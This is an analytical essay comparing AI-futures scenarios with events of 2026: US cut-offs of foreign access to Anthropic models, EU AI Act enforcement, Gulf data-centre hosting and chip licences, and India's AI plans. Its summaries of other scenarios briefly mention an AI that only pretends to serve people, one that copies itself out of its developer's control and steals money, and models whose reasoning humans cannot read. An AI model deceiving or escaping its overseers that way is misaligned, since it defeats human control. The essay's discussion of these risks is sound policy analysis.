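The scenario's website is dated 11 June 2026. On 12 June, the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful models, a power some Europeans had already been calling a "kill switch", according to Nolan's *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (2026). Birchall's *This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be* (2026) reports that the order covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and came with little warning. Schaefer, who mentions only Fable, dates the order two days after the scenario's release and says it covered foreign citizens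 and anyone outside the United States.

Schaefer thought events had already moved faster than the scenario, in which the United States doesn't block Europe's access to frontier models until 2029. As he described it, the real order was also broader, because it applied to all foreigners, while Britain and Japan keep their access in the scenario. The scenario does include milder restrictions earlier, with the best American cyber models reaching Europe two to six months late by 2027.

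Three days after the order, the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called it a significant step towards making such cut-offs normal. In the accompanying note, the council compared the American approach to China's because the state now asserts control over AI in both countries.

The order is good evidence for one of the scenario's central claims, that European access to American AI depends on the US government's permission. It is much weaker evidence for the scenario's later economic collapse, which requires years of restricted access and no adequate substitute. Even a short suspension gives a company reason to keep a second supplier ready, and if many European companies did so, the next cut-off would do less damage.

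### Objections and the writers' replies

Several experts told Schaefer that the scenario gets Brussels wrong or recommends the wrong things. Giorgos Verdi of the Open Markets Institute Europe called it unfair to portray EU officials as out of touch with AI, though he saw "a small drop of truth" in the portrayal, given the poor communication between Brussels and Silicon Valley. Nicole Lemke of the think tank Interface was more sympathetic, and thought European policymakers had given up on the frontier too quickly without admitting how big a bet that was. *A scenario for the harmonised future* satirises the scenario's picture of Brussels. In it, a company in Texas starts building more compute than Europe has ever commissioned, and Brussels responds by updating a list of frequently asked questions.

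The proposal to build data centres with American companies drew the sharpest criticism. Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe said it would give Europe "a false sense of security". He would rather strengthen what Europe is already good at, such as lithography, chip packaging and specialised models. Other critics pointed out that a story about the dangers of depending on American AI ends by recommending more American data centres with fewer rules, which is close to what the technology industry already wants. One of the seven writers works at Google DeepMind and another is a partner in a venture capital fund. They took part in a personal capacity, and the group says it received no money from the AI industry.

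Daan Juijn, one of the lead writers, replied that few European companies can build data centres on the necessary scale. In Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*, he says he would prefer European owners and sustainable power, but he thinks Europe should assume that it has lost the competition in large language models. American companies would guarantee access in return for permission to build. He told Schaefer that, in the worst case, Europe could cut the power to American data centres on its soil.

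The Fable order shows how little a company's guarantee may be worth. It restricted whom an American company could serve, and the company would presumably have had to obey wherever its computers were. A contract with Anthropic wouldn't have helped much, and neither would a data centre in Germany, unless Germany was willing to switch it off. Threatening to do so might work if the data centre mostly served Americans, but if it mostly served Germans, a shutdown would hurt them first.

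Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute objected that more and larger data centres could speed up the development of AI that nobody yet knows how to control. The writers agree that advanced AI could go badly wrong, even causing human extinction, and say they deliberately left most of this out. They think Europe must keep some power before it can reduce any risk. But if Europe gains its influence by helping to build dangerous systems faster, it may have less time to use that influence.

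Critics also complain that the story treats a Europe that sides with neither power as simply weak. Europe has better relations with the United States and China than they have with each other, and it is a rich market for companies that need steady revenue. In the story, both powers punish it for refusing to side with them. Yet the Americans' greatest fear in March 2031 is that China will get ASML's technology, and cutting Europe off from American AI would push it towards China, the one country that could help it. The story's answer is that the Americans have stockpiled enough machines to outlast Europe. That explains how they could manage without ASML, but not why they would risk letting China get its technology.

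The writers object to neutrality only when it comes without any means of defending it. They hope that a coalition of middle powers could mediate between the United States and China, and think this might be the coalition's most important work.

### Europe in five other futures

The five scenarios in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, which Juijn also co-wrote a year earlier, give Europe a wider range of roles. They differ mainly in how fast AI improves and how far its development is concentrated in one dominant actor. Each has two endings. The roles in the last column are an interpretation.

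| Scenario | What Europe does | The two endings | Europe's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | One country's top company almost reaches the frontier | *A Bright Winter*: slower progress gives people time to adapt. *Decentralised Mayhem*: criminals misuse open models | Contender |
| Big AI | Opens its Gigafactories but stays 12 to 18 months behind | *The Agent Economy*: AI does much of America's office work. *Silicon Blackmail*: companies force governments to weaken their rules | Defeated regulator, then client |
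| Diplomacy | Gives 35 percent of the Gigafactories' compute to safety research | *Licensed Utopia*: a treaty licenses advanced AI. *Unstable Pause*: the US–China truce erodes | Regulator, with others |
| Arms Race | Protests against American policy, then backs down | *Hot War*: China invades Taiwan. *Multipolar World*: an uneasy truce leaves three blocs | Client, or contender in the second ending |
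| Take-off | Gives up on a European champion and concentrates on using AI | *The Cognitive Revolution*: self-improving AI brings abundance. *Loss of Control*: AI only pretends to serve people | Client |

Parts of *Europe 2031* already appear in Arms Race, by Özcan and colleagues, in which the United States uses the same product rule to stop European equipment sales to China in 2027. The EU reveals a secret American AI project in protest, then softens its position when the United States threatens to withdraw its AI products. The two studies share an author, so they don't support each other independently.

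The differences between the scenarios allow a rough test of what *Europe 2031* recommends. Heavy government spending on large data centres turns out worst in Plateau, where AI shares collapse and small models run on people's phones. The data centres help in Diplomacy, where European compute goes to safety research, and they would help in Take-off, where an American company publishes a powerful model but others must find the hardware to run it.

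Big AI is harder to reconcile with *Europe 2031*. In that scenario, Europe's Gigafactories match the largest American data centres, but three American companies still control about 85 percent of the market for advanced AI. When the EU tries to limit their use of training data, they threaten to leave, European businesses panic, and the EU weakens the rules in exchange for minor concessions. Europe's compute doesn't protect it, because its companies depend on American products.

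Defences against hacking would be worth having in nearly all of these futures. Attackers use open models in both Plateau and Take-off, and in *Europe 2031* the worst-defended organisations are the first to suffer. That scenario's five recommendations don't include such defences, although the Centre counts resilience among its main lessons. Labour reforms would be useful wherever AI replaces office work quickly, and if it didn't, they would do less harm than empty data centres.

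Europe gains the most influence in the futures where it helps other powers trust each other. In Diplomacy, an AI copies itself out of its developer's control and steals about $140,000 before anyone stops it. This frightens governments into cooperating, and Europe contributes compute and a research body nicknamed "CERN for AI". In Multipolar World, the United States and China step back from nuclear war and need outsiders to check that they keep their promises, so the EU and several neutral countries monitor them. EU officials then argue that they can't inspect systems they don't understand, and so get permission to build their own advanced AI.

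That reverses the order in *Europe 2031*, where Europe needs power before it can work on safety. It is a hopeful path and depends on a severe crisis that stops short of disaster. Still, training inspectors and safety researchers would cost far less than building tens of gigawatts of data centres, and a European government could start without American chips or permission.

### What the AI Act can reach

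Europe's role as a regulator rests mainly on the AI Act, an EU law passed in 2024. It imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out how to meet them. Most leading American developers signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused. Uuk considers the code a European success that the scenario leaves out, and the scenario's writers say they strongly support the code.

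The Commission has been able to fine these developers only since August 2026, so the enforcement record is too short to support firm conclusions. EU governments have also loosened other parts of the law. An amending act that took effect in July postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

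Most companies would probably comply, because leaving Europe would cost them more than a fine. The maximum fine for a general-purpose model developer is normally 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover. A company with $100 billion in annual revenue, a quarter of it from Europe, would face a fine of up to $3 billion but lose $25 billion in revenue a year by leaving. It would rather obey or pay than leave, unless the rules required even more expensive changes.

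If an AI company is short of compute, it loses almost nothing by leaving Europe, because it can sell the same capacity to Americans or use it for its own research. This is the situation by 2029 in *Europe 2031*. A year earlier in the scenario, developers switch to models whose reasoning humans can't read. The EU's AI Office does nothing, because it is already in disputes with two American companies and its officials fear another. The regulator's power therefore depends on the chip market, which Europe influences mainly through ASML.

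The Act also gives the EU little power over a model that is not on sale in Europe. Mythos was such a model in April 2026. Britain had no comparable law, but its AI Security Institute tested Mythos because Anthropic valued the institute's expertise and invited it to. EU governments had to ask for access, and by June a few European organisations had been promised it. The same gap exists in *AI 2027* for models that OpenBrain uses only internally. To close it, the EU would need the right to inspect models before their developers decide to sell them, and it would have to enforce that right against companies whose computers and staff are mostly in the United States.

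## The Gulf states as investors and hosts of computing power

*Europe 2031* calls for American companies to build data centres in Europe, partly so that Europe could threaten to switch them off. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have already invited American companies in, and their state-backed firms are paying for much of the construction. Both countries have cheap energy, empty land and some of the world's largest state funds, but they depend on the United States for chips and for the best models. The influence they gain from this arrangement is a fair guide to how much other hosts could expect.

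### Four relations to a data centre

A state can pay for a data centre, host it, own its chips, or control who may use them. Headlines about "the UAE's" AI campus do not distinguish between these roles, which different parties often fill.

Amazon owns and runs data centres in the UAE and Bahrain, and the two countries only host them. Conversely, a unit of the Emirati AI company G42 runs data centres in Texas and New York, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East*. A single site can also involve several companies. At Oxagon, on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast, DataVolt will own and operate a campus that it is developing with HUMAIN, a Saudi state-backed AI company. The Amsterdam-based cloud company Nebius has a preliminary agreement to take up to half of the first 100 megawatts as a tenant, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026).

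Control doesn't follow from the other three. American companies design the chips, which remain subject to US export law abroad, so Washington can decide which foreign companies receive them and, within limits, who uses them. A host government can stop everyone from using the chips by cutting the power, but it can't give access to a customer that Washington rejects without risking its next delivery. An owner is slightly better off because it keeps the machines in a dispute, but they age quickly and replacements need American consent.

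Having chips also doesn't guarantee access to a model to run on them. The US order of June 2026 restricted Anthropic's best models to Americans, so Emirati customers would have lost access regardless of how many servers were in Abu Dhabi.

### The Emirati campus and its licences

The UAE–US AI Campus is a plan for 5 gigawatts of data centres on 26 square kilometres near Abu Dhabi. Stargate UAE is the campus's first gigawatt, which G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The other 4 gigawatts were still only planned in October 2026, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). Stargate's first 200 megawatts were due by the end of the year, and El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* ("Why Not Even War Is Stopping the AI Boom") described them that month as nearly finished.

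Reported costs for Stargate UAE differ in what they cover. *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (Cabral, 2026) quotes the minister, Omar Al Olama, as putting the whole 5-gigawatt campus at more than $30 billion. Reuters gives $30 billion for the first gigawatt alone, which would put the full campus at about $150 billion if each later gigawatt cost the same.

The US and the UAE announced the campus in May 2025, during a visit by President Trump. The US Department of Commerce said that G42 would build the campus and operate it with American companies, which could then offer fast service to nearly half the world's population. In exchange, the UAE promised to fund data centres in the United States "at least as large and as powerful" as its own and to bring its security rules closer to American ones. Reuters' *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*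 reported that the UAE could receive 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. Both governments would oversee security at the sites, with regular audits and checks by third parties, according to UAE Perspectives (2025).

The chips took longer. The UAE had agreed to cut its AI ties with China, but American worries about those ties still held up the final campus deal that autumn, as Maccioni (2025) reported for Reuters. Washington authorised exports in November 2025. In July 2026 it went further with a rule that Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out in full. Anyone sending advanced AI chips to the UAE still needs a licence, unless the final recipient and every end user are on an approved list. The list has three groups:

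- Emirati government agencies, but not state-owned companies or government contractors.
- G42 and its unit Core42, until 6 April 2027.
- Eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

To stay on the list after April, G42 and Core42 must "become US companies" or apply again. *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that the US government hasn't defined what that means. If it means American ownership, the UAE would keep its chips, but the company that owns them would no longer be Emirati.

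*BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026), a legal article on Mondaq, notes that the purchaser doesn't have to be on the list. Anyone not otherwise barred may pay for the chips, as long as Washington has approved the recipient and the users.

MGX, an investment company backed by the Emirati state, helped finance OpenAI's American data centres and raised $49 billion in July 2026 for one of the largest AI funds ever. Even so, it isn't on the approved list, and the Commerce Department promises only to "favorably review" licence applications that involve it. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC report, says that MGX had used a digital currency from a company linked to the Trump family for a $2 billion investment, but doesn't establish that the payment influenced the rule. Senator Elizabeth Warren criticised the rule and wanted the commerce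 secretary to testify about its security risks.

The Commerce Department's official reason for the new rule was more military than economic, citing the UAE's support for the American campaign against Iran. According to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology*, neither Israel nor Saudi Arabia has the same status. Because the US government granted this access in return for loyalty, it can withdraw it to press the UAE for more.

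The UAE's own models would not replace American ones. In DW's *How the Iran war impacts Abu Dhabi's AI plans* (2026, originally in Arabic), unnamed users call results from the Emirati model Jais "surprisingly poor", and independent researchers say the developers of a newer model, K2 Think, overstated its performance. UA.News' *Od ropy naftowej po sztuczną inteligencję* (2026) ("From Oil to Artificial Intelligence") reports that the state oil company ADNOC chose OpenAI's software in November 2026 to help plan its oil production and trading. This makes the country's most important industry more dependent on an American supplier, although ADNOC says its own specialists will still make the important decisions.

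### HUMAIN's plans and its running capacity

Saudi Arabia launched HUMAIN in May 2025, with Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman as its chairman. The company aims to have about 3 gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2030 and more than 6 by 2034. It currently operates much less, though it says customers are already using its systems with Nvidia and AMD chips.

| Project | Promised | Position in late 2026 |
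|---|---|---|
| UAE–US AI Campus | 5 GW | First 200 MW due by the end of the year |
| HUMAIN, all sites | 3 GW by 2030, over 6 GW by 2034 | Some systems running; 14 MW of Nvidia chips due to start going in |
| Oxagon campus | 360 MW in the first phase | 100 MW under construction, to open from late 2027 |
| Amazon's AI zones in Saudi Arabia | Up to 150,000 chips in Riyadh | Up to 50 MW planned by 2028 in the first zone |

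Announcements often measure computing power in different units, some in chips and others in megawatts, which makes it hard to tell how much of a promise has been met. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) gives both units for HUMAIN's latest order: 84 megawatts for about 27,000 chips, or roughly 3 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment. Amwal's *هُومَان تتسلم أول شحنة من أحدث رقاقات الذكاء الاصطناعي من NVIDIA* ("HUMAIN Receives First Shipment of Nvidia's Latest AI Chips") describes an AI zone in Riyadh where Amazon would install and manage up to 150,000 chips. At the same ratio, that many chips would need more than 450 megawatts. Amazon has since announced 50 megawatts for Saudi Arabia's first AI zone, enough for about 16,000 chips. If this is the same zone, Amazon has scheduled about a ninth of the agreed maximum.

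HUMAIN also needs Washington's permission for its chips. In November 2025 it received approval for 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, when it expected to need 400,000 within four years, according to Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive*. Amwal reports a later plan for up to 600,000 in three years, about 6 percent of which the first approval covered.

HUMAIN also doesn't have enough tenants yet. It plans to sign up customers before it builds, then borrow against their contracts. Fifty megawatts of the new Nvidia chips are for an American client it hasn't named. Nebius is its first major international customer at Oxagon, and HUMAIN has a separate agreement with France's Mistral to develop AI for the region, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* (2026). These European ties give HUMAIN other customers and another source of models,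 but not another source of chips, because Nebius would be renting American ones.

Most of HUMAIN's money so far comes from the Saudi state. Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* reports that the state oil company Aramco bought 49 percent of HUMAIN in November 2026, the kingdom's main state fund kept 51 percent, and a national infrastructure fund agreed to lend up to $667 million. HUMAIN is seeking another $2.5 billion for a data centre fund that would be open to foreign investors. The response from those investors will be better evidence of demand than HUMAIN's gigawatt targets.

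### The war with Iran

The war began in February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes on Iran. Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces, and its attacks in March damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April the Iranian military released a video with a map of the Stargate UAE site, which is near an air base used by American troops. Satellite images showed damage to two more Amazon sites in Bahrain in July, after Iran claimed to have hit them with missiles. Parts of Amazon's cloud service in the region were still not working in September.

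Construction continued despite the conflict. An executive at Khazna, the G42-backed developer of the campus, told Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) that there had been no delivery delays because the equipment was already on site. He has an obvious interest in reassuring customers, but other reports also describe continued work. His explanation doesn't apply to the later phases, whose equipment hasn't arrived. Disruption in the Strait of Hormuz, the Gulf's only outlet to the ocean, makes heavy goods slower and more expensive to import, and ORF Middle East (2026) found that war-risk insurance for Gulf shipping had risen severalfold.

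The plans for the campus will probably change. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* cited six unnamed people, four of whom expected a network of smaller sites across the country. Officials were considering underground halls, interceptors for drones and missiles, and facilities inside mountains for the most sensitive data. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

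Spreading data centres across several sites makes it harder to destroy them all at once. But chips that train a large model together work best when they are close to each other, and every site needs its own grid connection, cooling and backup power. One security firm that sells walls and armoured panels estimates that they add 5 to 7 percent to a data centre's cost. Air defences and tunnels would cost more.

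Electricity is probably the Gulf's best asset, though the UAE doesn't have enough spare for the full campus. The country used about 173 terawatt-hours in 2025, of which data centres took 3. One gigawatt running all year uses nearly 9 terawatt-hours, so five gigawatts would need about 44, a quarter of current national consumption. State companies are building a solar plant with 5.2 gigawatts of panels and enough batteries to supply 1 gigawatt day and night from 2027, and a 1-gigawatt gas-fired plant for data centres. These sources are inside the UAE, so closing the strait would be unlikely to cut off their power directly. But a long closure would reduce the oil and gas income that pays for such projects.

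The war also affected AI through Qatar. Strikes on its gas complex at Ras Laffan disrupted the world's supply of helium, which chip factories use for cooling. ORF Middle East reports that the effects reached Samsung and SK Hynix, the two Korean companies that make most of the memory for AI training, and cites projections of shortages into 2027. By the deletion test used earlier, Qatar is part of the real history of AI, even though it is rarely considered an AI power.

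Investors have reacted to this in different ways. MGX raised its $49 billion during the conflict, but Saudi Arabia postponed its main investment conference after a Houthi attack on Riyadh's airport in October killed at least 13 people. Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues found in *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war* that local investors were undeterred and foreign ones were divided. Winston Ma, a professor at New York University, told them that without long-term commitments from Western companies and clear American rules, the projects could become expensive buildings "with empty servers".

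### Did earlier scenarios miss the Gulf?

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* warned in 2024 against putting the largest American data centres in the Middle East. The US government chose the opposite policy a year later.

The criticism fits *AI 2027* better, because nothing Gulf governments do in it affects the plot. It came out in April 2025, a month before the campus and HUMAIN were announced, so it could not have taken either into account. But Gulf investment in AI was already public. The New Lines Institute (2026) dates a $1.5 billion initiative by Microsoft and G42 to 2024 and a $1.4 trillion Emirati investment framework with the United States to March 2025. MGX's part in OpenAI's American data centres was public by January 2025. The claim that the large deals came only after publication is therefore true only of hosting.

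Leaving something out of a scenario is a failure of foresight only if the writers could have known about it and including it would have changed the story. Hosting also fails the second condition. Even if all of Stargate UAE were running by October 2027, when the decisive vote in *AI 2027* takes place, it would use less than 2 percent as much electricity as American data centres are likely to be using. Investment meets the first condition but probably not the second. MGX's whole fund is about 7 percent of what the largest American technology companies expected to spend on compute in 2026 alone. Losing that money would hurt some developers but would be unlikely to change which company leads.

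The slowdown ending, in which the Middle East becomes irrelevant, is harder to defend. Gulf state funds own shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, and shares in a company that builds superintelligence might be worth more than all their oil. A writer revising that chapter would have to decide whether the American government honours those shares. If it did, some Gulf states would be very rich, even as bystanders. If it didn't, they would have a reason to stop investing years earlier.

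A search in English turned up one set of scenarios with a Gulf state near its centre, and there may well be others in Arabic. Scenarica (2026), in *The Third Pole*, a little-known investment newsletter, gives four futures for countries that want AI independent of the two powers, with a probability for each:

| Future | Probability |
|---|---|
| Countries build separate national systems and never coordinate | 35% |
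| France, the UAE and India form a third group of AI suppliers | 30% |
| Japan and South Korea lead in AI for robots and factories | 20% |
| American companies absorb the national projects | 15% |

The newsletter Scenarica describes the UAE as hedging by working with OpenAI and Mistral at the same time. It also calls Stargate UAE the model for absorption, in which American models run on American chips behind a local brand. Scenarica wrote this in spring 2026, before the July rule under which G42 can either become American or ask again for permission. That rule makes the newsletter's 15 percent estimate for absorption look low for the UAE. More than one of the four futures could also happen, since American companies could absorb the Emirati projects while Japan and South Korea succeed with robots.

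### A demand to cut off a tenant

Suppose an Indonesian AI company with a Chinese shareholder is renting 50 megawatts in Abu Dhabi in February 2027. US officials decide the company is a security risk and tell the UAE to cut it off. This example is invented, but it is plausible given the US limits of November 2026 on Chinese companies that rent chips abroad.

If an American company runs the servers, the US government can order it to close a tenant's account. The Emirati government could protest or take over the building, but it couldn't make the company's engineers keep the service going.

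If G42 owns and runs the servers, US officials have to work through G42. They might argue that the tenant needed approval all along, because the July rule requires approval for every end user. But the rule doesn't settle whether a customer who rents computing time is an end user. If so, G42 has already broken the conditions. Otherwise, US officials need another legal basis or have to rely on pressure. They have plenty of ways to apply it, such as refusing to extend G42's approval, which runs out on 6 April.

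G42 could refuse the demand and keep serving the tenant with the chips it has. Washington could then withhold further deliveries without having to switch off the installed chips. With 200 megawatts installed out of a planned 5 gigawatts, 96 percent of the campus's planned capacity would still lack chips. If world AI compute kept growing at its recent rate, two years without deliveries would also cut G42's share of it to less than a tenth of what it had been. Chinese chips are a poor alternative, because Huawei makes too few and buying them would break the UAE's promise to Washington.

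The Emirati government has stronger options than G42. It could slow its promised investments in the United States, nominally worth more than $1 trillion. American companies that were counting on the money would then lobby on its behalf. It could also threaten to cut power to American tenants, but in early 2027 that would deprive them of very little capacity and scare away future tenants. It would be making either move during a conflict in which it depends on American military support.

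The tenant can copy its models and data to another country if it gets some warning, but finding 50 megawatts of chips elsewhere could take many months. Indonesia's government could object, but it has little to offer the UAE that compares with the next delivery of Nvidia chips.

The UAE would probably comply, since one customer's rent isn't worth risking 4.8 gigawatts. It could get something in return, such as a longer approval for G42, compensation, or a few months' notice for the tenant. But complying would damage the UAE's plan to sell computing power to Africa and Asia, because other customers from outside the United States would learn that their contracts with an Emirati company depend on American consent.

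In this case the host and the United States each have a veto over who uses the chips. The US veto is stronger because the United States can put its chips elsewhere, while the UAE has no other source that could supply enough of them. This imbalance could shrink as the campus grows. At five gigawatts, the campus would use about 8 percent as much power as American data centres are likely to use in 2027, and a shutdown would badly hurt the companies that relied on it. Electricity is also scarce in the United States, where projects totalling about 2,300 gigawatts are waiting for grid connections. A host that can supply power quickly could ask for notice periods and protection for its tenants before it agrees to build the later phases.

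## AI futures written from India

India has more than a sixth of the world's people and millions of software workers, but it appears only once in *AI 2027*, among the countries demanding a pause. Indian officials and researchers have written a lot about their country's AI future, mostly about jobs, growth and public services. They rarely discuss who will build the most powerful systems.

### Contender, swing state or adopter

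To be a third contender, India would need models close to the frontier, the chips and money to keep them there, and supplies that neither the United States nor China could cut off. A swing state needs less technology, but both powers must want something from it, it must be able to side with either, and its choice must affect which of them comes out ahead. A large adopter only has to spread AI through its economy, using anyone's models. It could gain a great deal and still be a bystander if its suppliers could easily do without it.

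Abhishek Singh, who runs the Indian government's IndiaAI Mission, told Sharma (2026), in *Not in AGI race, sovereignty is our aim*, "We are not...into the race for artificial general intelligence."

The Mission's budget fits that position. It has about $1.25 billion for five years, and by June 2026 it had arranged access to more than 45,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, according to Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance*. If each matched an Nvidia H100, they would make up about 0.3 percent of the world total. The UAE may import that many chips in about a month. Private data centres in India have more GPUs, but the Mission's pool is the part the government can direct.

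India may be short of more than chips. The IndiaAI Mission had granted 237 projects about 9.3 million GPU-hours by July, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). Its whole pool of GPUs could supply that in under nine days, though the 9.3 million figure may leave out compute reserved for companies building large models. The firms that supply the chips will probably also sell capacity to foreign customers, as Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reported in October.

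The Mission has chosen 20 model projects to support. One result, Socket AI's EKA-1, has 26 billion parameters and was trained on 7.5 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the training took at most 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a seventeenth of the estimate for GPT-4, which came out in 2023. EKA-1 handles more than 100 human and programming languages and can run on computers with no internet connection. This makes it useful to an Indian ministry or bank, but it doesn't make India a contender in the US–China race. Sarvam, one of the best-known Indian developers, has been raising $300 million, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. OpenAI raised about 400 times as much in one round.

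Indian developers also depend on American hardware. ZenteiQ trained two other new Indian models on Google's chips, and American companies run most of the cloud services that Indian businesses use.

Investors have promised much larger sums for data centres. Oneindia's *New Delhi Declaration On AI Adopted* puts the commitments made around the February 2026 summit at more than $250 billion. If that total includes Reliance's pledge of $110 billion and Adani's pledge of $100 billion by 2035, most of the money is Indian. Google has announced a $15 billion AI hub in Visakhapatnam. The chips would still need American approval, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) warns that water, energy and the electricity grid will limit construction. Deloitte expects AI to need another 40 to 50 terawatt-hours of electricity a year in India by 2030, about as much as the planned Emirati campus would use.

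### Two futures for software workers

The most detailed government work on India's AI future is about employment. NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, wrote *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* (2025) with the Boston Consulting Group and NASSCOM, the technology industry's association. India had 7.5 to 8 million technology workers in 2023. In the roadmap, that number falls to 6 million by 2031 if India carries on as before, and rises to 10 million if government, universities and companies act together. Customer service employs another 2 to 2.5 million people, and the corresponding figures for 2031 are 1.8 million and 3.1 million.

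The "up to 4 million new opportunities" in technology promised in a foreword to the roadmap are the difference in jobs between its two outcomes. The better outcome adds 2 to 2.5 million jobs to the 2023 total. The roadmap's advisers included executives from IBM, Infosys and Tech Mahindra, which would benefit from the public training programme it recommends.

The projection can be roughly reproduced, because the number of workers equals the industry's revenue divided by revenue per worker. NITI Aayog expects revenue to grow by 3 to 9 percent a year and revenue per worker by 5 to 8 percent, as AI takes over routine tasks and the remaining staff do more valuable work. Starting from 7.75 million workers, eight years of growth at those rates would give these totals:

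| | Revenue per worker grows 5% a year | Revenue per worker grows 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue grows 3% a year | 6.6 million workers | 5.3 million workers |
| Revenue grows 9% a year | 10.5 million workers | 8.3 million workers |

If revenue grows 3 percent a year, it is 27 percent higher after eight years, while employment is 14 to 32 percent lower. India's export figures could therefore look healthy for years while graduates struggle to find work. In an early sign of this, hiring has flattened relative to output, according to Storyboard18's *AI infrastructure risks pose threat to India’s IT job engine* (2026).

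Revenue might not grow at all, though. The industry earns about $265 billion a year. In more than 35 pilot projects, BCG found that AI raised productivity in software development by 10 to 20 percent overall, and by 50 to 60 percent for simple applications. If $200 billion of the industry's revenue comes from exports billed by the hour, and clients want the same work at the same hourly price, a 20 percent productivity gain would reduce exports to $167 billion. A 60 percent gain would reduce them to $125 billion.

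For exports to stay level, clients would have to order 20 or 60 percent more work. They might do so, since cheaper software makes more projects worthwhile, but they might also use AI to do the work themselves, in which case the Indian company would lose the whole contract. The pilots date from 2025 or earlier, and American developers now let AI write most of their code, so the higher figure may soon be more accurate.

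India would also lose money by depending on foreign models. If Indian companies kept all $200 billion of exports but spent a tenth of that revenue on American AI, the country's net earnings would drop by $20 billion.

AI could shrink or expand customer service work in India. Chatbots can answer simple questions, but live translation and software that softens accents let Indian staff take calls that companies used to handle closer to the customer.

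In February 2026 NITI Aayog published a more ambitious target for the industry of $750 to $850 billion by 2035, according to IANS's *India's technology services sector can scale to $750–850 billion by 2035*. Reaching it would require growth of at least 11 percent a year, while NITI Aayog's most optimistic estimate for IT services four months earlier was 9 percent. The later figure seems more like a goal than a forecast, though the two may cover slightly different activities.

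The jobs roadmap barely mentions the United States and China, citing them as examples of countries that teach AI in schools. It also describes foreign AI companies competing with Indian ones for contracts. Its calculation does not include superintelligence. If AI could do nearly all programming by 2031, neither of the roadmap's two outcomes would be much use as a guide.

### A crash instead of a takeoff

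The Finance Ministry's *Economic Survey 2025–26* describes three possible courses for the world economy in 2026. Convergence Now's *India’s Economic Survey Flags Risk of Global Shock From Leveraged AI Investments* gives their probabilities. Continued volatility without a general crisis has a 40 to 45 percent chance, and a disorderly shift to a world of rival powers is equally likely. The third, a crisis that could be worse than the one in 2008, has a 10 to 20 percent chance.

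In NDTV's *'Worse Than 2008'*, AI helps cause the crisis by falling short of investors' expectations. The companies building AI data centres rely on long-term finance, a small number of customers and ambitious schedules. If their plans fail during a geopolitical conflict, the losses could spread through the financial system. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the trouble comes from AI becoming too capable.

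The ministry's economists also advise India to stay out of the contest to build frontier models. They prefer cheap applications that suit India's labour market and limited resources, according to The Week's *Economic Survey 2025–26* (2026). They consider India's late start an advantage because the country can avoid the expensive, energy-intensive approach of those that went first. This advice is sensible if AI progress levels off or if good models stay cheap and available, but riskier if the best systems pull far ahead and their owners stop selling them.

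### Superintelligence as a security risk

The clearest Indian argument for taking superintelligence seriously is *India's AI Gambit* (Waslekar, Futehally and Kutty, 2026), a report from Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai. It draws on an online discussion with almost 90 participants and on interviews at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. The chairman of the government's National Security Advisory Board launched the report.

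The policy paper by Waslekar and colleagues contains no dated story. The main danger it describes is India's dependence on foreign AI. American and Chinese developers use AI to speed up scientific discovery, India keeps building applications with their models, and the owners restrict access in a crisis. If superintelligence arrives without global safeguards, India is "caught between the technological dominance of the U.S. and China" and can't influence rules on which its survival depends. Waslekar and colleagues believe India could do nothing at that point, so they recommend acting earlier by doubling the Mission's GPUs by 2028, requiring a national security report on every imported model, and having the National Security Council run scenario exercises.

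The chip comparison makes India look much closer to China than it is. It lists 38,000 GPUs for India and 110,000 H100-level GPUs for China, a ratio of about one to three, but the Chinese figure probably covers only large known clusters. The Mission's pool is roughly one forty-fourth of the later estimate for China, which is nearly 2 million.

The researchers they interviewed mostly rejected their concern about superintelligence, for several reasons:

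- Jai Asundi, who directs a policy research centre, worries more that poor and rural Indians won't have access to AI at all.
- Sundaraparipurnan Narayanan, an AI ethics researcher, thinks India's real risks are biased data, surveillance, opaque government and fragile supply chains.
- Srinivasa Chakravarthy, a neuroscientist at the institute, points out that people have lived with nuclear energy despite its dangers.
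- Mitesh Khapra, who leads a group building AI for Indian languages, thinks people sometimes worry too much, and suggests starting with uses where bias matters little.

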